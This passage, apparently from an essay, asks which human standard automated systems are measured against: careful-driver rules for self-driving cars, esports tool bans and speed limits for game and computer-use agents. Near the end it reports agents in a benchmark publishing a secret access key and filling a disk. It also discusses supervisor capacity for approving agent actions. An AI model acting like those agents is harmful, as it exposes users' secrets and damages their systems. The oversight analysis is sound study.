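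Carmakers and consumer advocates criticised the draft on similar grounds. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents manufacturers, supported the rules overall but objected that the "competent and careful" standard lacks a defined baseline and a method for demonstrating equivalence. Consumer Reports (2026) called a hypothetical human driver insufficient without objective criteria. It also cited its survey of 2,130 American adults, in which 68% wanted stricter vehicle safety standards for automated cars than for ordinary ones. This suggests many people would not accept a minimum standard set at the level of a typical driver.

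According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), the rules rely less on pass/fail tests than on a safety case, the manufacturer's documented argument that its system is safe. In May 2026 Britain proposed guidance under which manufacturers would explain how they determine and apply the standard. They could use either a reference driver or rules of good behaviour, and the guidance would take national differences into account (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, 2026). This flexibility is sensible given how badly the fixed numbers did in near-crashes. But two manufacturers could then meet the same standard with quite different humans in mind, and the approval authority would have to notice that difference.

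The safety principles under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 must aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". In 2025 the government set the second half of 2027 as its target for full implementation. British law already used nearly the same phrase to judge people. A motorist commits careless driving by falling below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver. That standard describes how people ought to drive, so it doesn't drop if most drivers follow too closely, and a survey of typical drivers couldn't set its numerical limits.

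### What other drivers expect

A car can meet a minimum safety standard and still be hard for other people to predict. Regulation 157 has separate provisions for this. A lane change must be "predictable and manageable" for others, and the car should move steadily within its lane to avoid confusing them. But the regulation doesn't specify who has to be able to predict the car, or how well.

The anticipation model's caution can surprise other drivers. Suppose the automated car slows by 5 metres per second because a car 60 metres ahead has drifted slightly. If the driver behind brakes in the same way after a delay, the gap shrinks by the speed lost multiplied by the delay. A delay of 1.15 seconds shortens it by 5.75 metres, and a surprised driver's delay of two seconds shortens it by 10. When a car visibly cuts in, the driver behind may see it too and brake at the same moment, in which case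 the gap hardly changes. Olleja and colleagues didn't simulate following traffic, so their results show that the model brakes unusually early but not how often this would surprise the driver behind.

Caution can have the same effect at low speed. Suppose four drivers in five pull out of a side road when they see a five-second gap in traffic, but an automated car waits for an eight-second gap. The driver behind sees a five-second gap, assumes the car ahead has gone, and rolls into it while looking back at the traffic. The driver behind is at fault, and the automated car was careful and lawful, but a car that took the five-second gap, as most drivers do, would have avoided the collision.

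Waymo moved towards typical behaviour in 2025, when it made its cars more assertive so that they would hesitate less and fit in better with traffic. In September of that year, police in San Bruno, California, stopped one of its cars after an illegal U-turn but couldn't issue a ticket because there was no driver. In December the company recalled its software after its cars had repeatedly passed stopped school buses, and the school district in Austin, Texas, asked it to keep its cars off the road while children were getting on and off. Assertiveness was not necessarily the cause, since a car may also pass a bus because it has misread the scene, but the incidents made the change harder to defend. Programming a whole fleet to bend rules to keep traffic moving makes company policy of something people tolerate in a single taxi driver.

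### Typical drivers in the simulator, a careful one on the road

*Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (Cornelisse and Vinitsky, 2024) describes a way to train simulated drivers to be both competent and human-like. Programs that only imitate recordings of human driving tend to crash when they share a road with one another. Cornelisse and Vinitsky instead trained drivers on roads shared with copies of themselves, with a small penalty for departing from a program that imitates people (the KL penalty described earlier is of this kind). The imitator had learned from only 30 minutes of human driving. The resulting drivers reached their goals 93% of the time and collided 3% of the time. They also stayed close to recorded human driving and did better on indirect measures of coordination with it, particularly in highly interactive scenes.

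A collision rate of 3% in short traffic scenes would be disastrous on a real road, but the researchers mainly wanted realistic traffic for training and testing automated cars. For that purpose the reference should be typical drivers, including those who speed or cut in, because the automated car will meet them. As in *Overcooked*, the agent being trained doesn't have to copy its partners, so the reference for the automated car can be a careful driver.

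Training with typical drivers teaches a car what to expect from them, but those drivers also have to anticipate what the car will do. The law often leaves the car enough room to behave predictably. If both a five-second and an eight-second gap are safe and legal, the car can choose the one most people would take. A designer can do this by combining a hard limit on unlawful and unsafe actions with distribution matching.

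That doesn't help where typical behaviour is unlawful. If nearly everyone on a road drives 10 km/h over the limit, an automated car must either break the law or be among the slowest vehicles there. Regulation 157 requires the car to obey traffic rules. It also allows the car to follow custom in one case, by leaving its lane to make way for an ambulance if national rules or "common practise by other road users" require it, but it has no such exception for speed. I think the car should keep to the limit and help other drivers predict what it will do, for example by holding a steady speed and slowing early and gently.

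## Software agents: unaided or tool-assisted humans as the reference

The reference driver in Regulation 157 has driver-assistance systems, and a person at a computer may have much more help. Some tools multiply a person's measured speed even though the person types and clicks no faster, so a designer who limits a software agent to human speed must say which tools the human had.

### When a record measures the keyboard

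Korzekwa notes that with modified settings and hardware, a key held down can repeat more than 100 times a second, or 6,000 actions per minute. In the button game, a player with such a keyboard could reach more than eight times the record of 12 presses a second by holding down a key.

Key repeat also affects records of real play. Korzekwa describes ten seconds in which the StarCraft II professional Serral took 100 actions, a rate of 600 APM. About a third of them were orders to turn larvae into new units, which he gave by holding down a key for a few hundred milliseconds. Without those orders, his rate was about 400 APM.

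The repeated orders matter most for a burst limit. If a designer set the limit at the half-second maximum from this recording, an agent could make about 33 actions in half a second. At that speed, Serral's keyboard could only repeat one order, whereas the agent could send 33 units to 33 different places.

Counting software doesn't reliably solve this. According to Liquipedia's *Actions per Minute*, a page about the original StarCraft, there is no standard way to calculate APM. One program excludes very fast repetition from a player's effective actions as redundant. That would remove the keyboard's contribution, but it would also understate what Serral achieved, because his repeated orders were useful. A better rule, for both agents and people, would count a run of identical orders as one press and separately count every order that differs from the last.

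### Where competitions draw the line

Competitions have long had to decide which tools players may use. Organisers have disqualified people for using a mouse with programmed macros, according to a *Motherboard* article that Canaan and colleagues discuss. The article compared OpenAI Five to a team using such mice. The agent could specify its targets directly and include an offset and a delay of up to four frames in a single order, which would take a person several key presses and a mouse movement.

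The comparison is fair, and if anything understates the agent's advantage. A macro plays back a fixed sequence, so it helps only when the situation suits that sequence, whereas OpenAI Five could compose a new order each time it acted.

Valve, which publishes the team shooter Counter-Strike 2, drew a more detailed line in August 2024. Players have to stop moving to shoot accurately. The quickest way to stop is to tap the key for the opposite direction, and the timing takes practice. Some keyboards had begun to handle the switch between the two keys automatically, a feature that the manufacturer Razer calls Snap Tap. PC Gamer's *Valve says 'we've decided to draw a clear line'* explains that the feature made a core skill trivially easy.

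Valve's announcement, which BLAST.tv quotes, bans automation "via scripting or hardware" that circumvents such skills. Valve may remove players from a match if it suspects them of automating several actions from a single input. According to the patch notes in Dust2.us' *CS2 8/19 Update* (2024), the game now ignores, by default, any key assignment that combines certain movement and attack commands. This also ended a shortcut for jumping and throwing a grenade at the same moment, which many players had used for years and were sorry to lose.

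GINX TV reports that by that autumn the biggest tournament organisers had adopted the rule, and that the team HEROIC forfeited a map it had won because one of its players had used Snap Tap by accident. Valve also gave people who run their own servers access to its detection system. According to a guide by the hardware retailer Evetech (2026), the rule was still in force in July 2026, and keyboards that merely register a press sooner don't inherently break it.

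Valve's reference human can use a very fast keyboard, as long as each press produces only one action. This rule is convenient for agents too, because a designer can enforce it without measuring human performance. It doesn't limit how fast the presses may come, so the agent still needs a rate limit.

Measuring that rate from recordings of professionals requires knowing which tools they used. esports.gg reports that, before the ban, an analysis of match recordings revealed a growing number of professionals quietly using the feature at tournaments. A designer who measured how quickly humans stop and shoot at those events would have included some keyboard-assisted play. Filtering it out afterwards may not help much. In Dexerto's *Counter-Strike 2 players report being wrongly kicked*, players complain that Valve's system removed them for ordinary movement. They have an obvious reason to say so,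 but if some of them are right, skilled unaided movement can look the same as movement automated by a keyboard.

### If tools are part of the person

Bans on tools seem to assume that we can tell the player from the tool. Canaan and colleagues raise an objection based on the extended-mind thesis of the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, which holds that a resource outside someone's head can count as part of their thinking. For example, a notebook can count if it does for one person what memory does for another.

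Applied to behavioural limits, the objection runs as follows:

1. An agent may do no better than the best human.
2. A human's tools are part of the human.
3. The agent's own program is a tool that a human could use.
4. The best human therefore does at least as well as the agent, whatever the agent does.

If the reference human may use the same kind of agent that the limit is meant to restrain, the limit restrains nothing. In chess, this argument leads to a match in which one algorithm chooses both players' moves. Canaan and colleagues call that absurd, but the equivalent is close to normal in an office. Commercial agents already browse the web, manage files and operate programs for their users, so an ordinary worker may well have one. A limit based on "a person with the usual tools" will rise each time those tools improve, unless it specifies the date at which the tools are assessed.

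I think the objection defeats any limit that uses the word "human" without listing the tools, but not one that lists them. Valve named coordination and reaction time as skills the game should reward, then banned the tools that replace them. It didn't need a theory of where a player's mind ends. A designer can likewise exclude any tool that takes over the ability the limit concerns. If the limit is on planning, for example, the reference human may use a fast keyboard but not a program that suggests moves. People will disagree about which abilities matter, but that is a disagreement about the purpose of the activity, and they can settle it without deciding whether a notebook is part of a mind.

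### Agents that use a computer

Computer-use agents carry out tasks in ordinary software, such as changing a document's layout or filing an expenses claim. Some receive a picture of the screen and respond with clicks and keystrokes, much as the League of Legends conditions would require. Others also get direct access, which may let them read a list of the buttons and text fields on a page, run code, or exchange data with a program without opening its window.

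*ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared these forms of access on 2,910 short tasks, such as filtering a table. GPT-5 mini completed 83.1% of them with a picture of the screen and a text description of its elements, but only 48.9% with the picture alone. The stronger GPT-5.4 did slightly better with the picture alone, completing 83.8% against 81.5% with both. Limiting agents to human-style access can therefore severely handicap one model without handicapping another.

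Agents that can work either through the screen or through code often avoid the screen. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a set of 108 long tasks from the research group XLANG Lab and its collaborators, reports that GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, file operations and direct exchanges with programs. Claude Opus 4.7 spent roughly 37% on these methods and roughly 37% on the screen. GPT-5.5's approach worked well on tasks with a structured interface, but less well when a requirement appeared only on the screen.

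These tests also need a reference human, but they use different ones. For *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025), two computer science students worked out the fewest steps a person would need for each of the 369 tasks in OSWorld, an earlier and easier test. They allowed keyboard shortcuts, which they thought a typical user would know. Outside operating-system tasks, they mostly ruled out scripts as too hard for a typical user. For *ComponentBench*, a human operator did every task twice and Guan and colleagues kept the shorter attempt, so their reference is someone who could try again after seeing the task.

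In 2025, agents were much slower than people. In an example from Abhyankar and colleagues, an agent took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which should take a person with basic skills under 30 seconds. On another task, one agent needed over 40 minutes for 50 steps, or about 48 seconds a step. Most of the time went on calls to large language models, which planned each action and checked the result.

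The same paper's best-known finding, that leading agents take 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary, overstates the extra steps on tasks the agents completed, because the ratio includes a penalty for failure. The best agent completed 41.4% of the tasks. Abhyankar and colleagues gave each completed task a credit equal to the necessary steps divided by the agent's steps, then reduced the total for steps spent on failed tasks. The result was 15.6%, and 41.4 divided by 15.6 is 2.7. The 4.3 comes from counting several human actions as one step when they need only one look at the screen. *UI-CUBE* (2025) compares steps more directly. Agents took 1.5 to 3.3 times as many steps as people on simple tasks, and 1.2 to 2.1 times as many on complex ones.

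By September 2026, the fastest agents may have become faster than people at some tasks. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) timed agents on standardised computers. The table compares some of its results for GPT-6 Astra with the human times in *OSWorld 2.0*.

| | Person (median) | GPT-6 Astra (mean) | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | about 2 minutes | 90 seconds | 91% |
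| OSWorld 2.0 | about 1.6 hours | 15 minutes | 75% |

The comparison is rough because Aggarwal and colleagues used only some of the tasks, and a mean isn't directly comparable with a median. The score of 75% includes partial credit, so many of the long tasks were unfinished after those 15 minutes, and a person would have had to find and complete the missing parts. People were still faster on very short tasks in August 2026, when Guan and colleagues reported an average human time of 4.8 seconds. The fastest agent they tested took 3.7 times as long as the matching human attempts, though they didn't test Astra.

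Astra is fast partly because it gives several commands after a single look at the screen. When Aggarwal and colleagues restricted it to one command per look, at a higher reasoning setting, its score on OSWorld stayed at 91.6% but its average time rose from 127 to 183 seconds. A rule like Valve's would therefore have increased the agent's average time by 44% without lowering its score.

### A thousand slow agents

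A limit on one agent's speed does little to limit what its owner can do with many agents. The people in *ComponentBench* averaged 2.7 steps in 4.8 seconds, or about 34 steps a minute. Suppose a designer caps each agent at 10 actions a minute, under a third of that rate. Someone who runs 1,000 of these agents still gets 10,000 actions a minute, about 300 times the human rate and more than the 6,000 a minute that a keyboard produces at 100 repeats a second.

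Even one capped agent can take more steps in a day than a person. A person working at 34 steps a minute for six hours, which few people could keep up, takes about 12,000 steps. The agent takes 14,400 because it runs for all 24 hours.

The designer therefore has to say what the cap applies to. Suppose the owner has five accounts with an online service and runs 200 agents in each.

| The cap of 10 actions a minute applies to | Total actions a minute |
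|---|---|
| Each agent | 10,000 |
| Each account | 50 |
| The owner | 10 |

A rate measured on a person covers everything that person does, so it corresponds most naturally to a cap on all of an owner's agents combined. If an owner runs 1,000 agents and each gets the full allowance, together they can act at the rate of 1,000 humans even though every agent obeys its limit.

For a single customer buying concert tickets, the cap should clearly apply to the owner, since nobody should get more chances than one person could. A token bucket shared among all the owner's agents would enforce it. For a company with 1,000 employees, the same cap would be far too strict, as each agent could act only once every 100 minutes. There the allowance should grow with the number of people whose work the agents do. The account is the easiest level to monitor, but it is a poor stand-in for a person when a whole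 department shares a login.

Research tests usually limit each agent's run. *OSWorld 2.0* allows up to 500 steps per task and adds a three-second pause after each action, so an agent that acts once per step takes fewer than 20 actions a minute. *ComponentBench* allows 20 steps. None of these numbers is obviously based on human use, since people needed 10 steps or fewer for 97.8% of the tasks in *ComponentBench*. Guan and colleagues also report how agents do within the number of steps the human took. That limit has a clear reference human, and the strongest model completes far fewer tasks within it. None of these limits restricts how many agents run at once, and *OSWorld 2.0* ran several test computers in parallel.

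A service that limits requests to protect its servers has no particular reason to base the limit on how many requests a person would make. The right limit depends on what those servers can handle, and 10,000 requests from one agent burden them as much as one request from each of 10,000 people.

### Choosing the tools

"Unaided" is hard to apply to office work, because tasks such as editing a spreadsheet already require software. The term makes more sense in a game, where it can mean that each button press produces one action. That definition suits a contest in which the human players follow the same rule and the organisers want hand speed to count.

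A person with ordinary tools is a better reference for an agent that shares a document with colleagues, because they need to recognise what it is doing. It is hard to decide which tools are ordinary. Keyboard shortcuts seem to count, but small scripts are less clear. Many accountants would consider them part of the job, while Abhyankar and colleagues mostly excluded scripts.

A human using the best available tools is the right comparison for a manager deciding whether an agent is worth buying. The realistic alternative may be a skilled employee with a script that does the job in seconds, and outperforming someone who clicks through menus doesn't show that the agent outperforms that employee. However, this reference is nearly useless for setting an upper limit on the agent, because the extended-mind objection fully applies to it.

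There is also a good argument against any human ceiling outside games. Canaan and colleagues point out that a high rate of actions, which looks unfair in a match, can be "extremely desirable" in real-world work. A company that pays for an agent to check 50,000 invoices gains nothing from limiting it to a clerk's speed, and slowness by itself does not make the work more careful.

More speed doesn't always help, though. Aggarwal and colleagues cut the delay between an action and the next screenshot from 2 or 3 seconds to at most 28 milliseconds, but Astra's average time on OSWorld rose from 89.5 to 99.0 seconds. It often took a screenshot before the program had reacted, and then had to take another.

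The stronger argument for human pace is that someone may have to follow the agent's work and stop it. *OSWorld 2.0* describes an agent that published a project containing a secret access key. Another agent noticed that about 398 megabytes of disk space were left, downloaded 372 megabytes of audio anyway, and filled the disk. An attentive supervisor with time to notice could have prevented either mistake. Direct access makes supervision harder because a change made by code may never appear on the screen.

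If that is the reason for the limit, the reference human is the supervisor, and the number to measure is how quickly that person can check an action. Suppose n agents each take a actions a minute, a share p of these actions needs approval, and one supervisor can check r a minute. The supervisor keeps up only if

$$n\,a\,p \le r$$

A supervisor who needs six seconds to check an action can check 10 a minute, enough to approve every action of one agent that takes 10 a minute. With 10 such agents, the supervisor can check one action in 10, and with 1,000 agents, one in 1,000.

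Slowing every agent to a hundredth of its speed would give the supervisor more time, but it would waste most of what the agents can do. It is usually better to let them work quickly on whatever is easy to undo, and make them wait for approval before they publish, pay or delete. This rule would have caught the secret key but not the full disk, because most lists of actions that need approval leave out downloads, which seem harmless.
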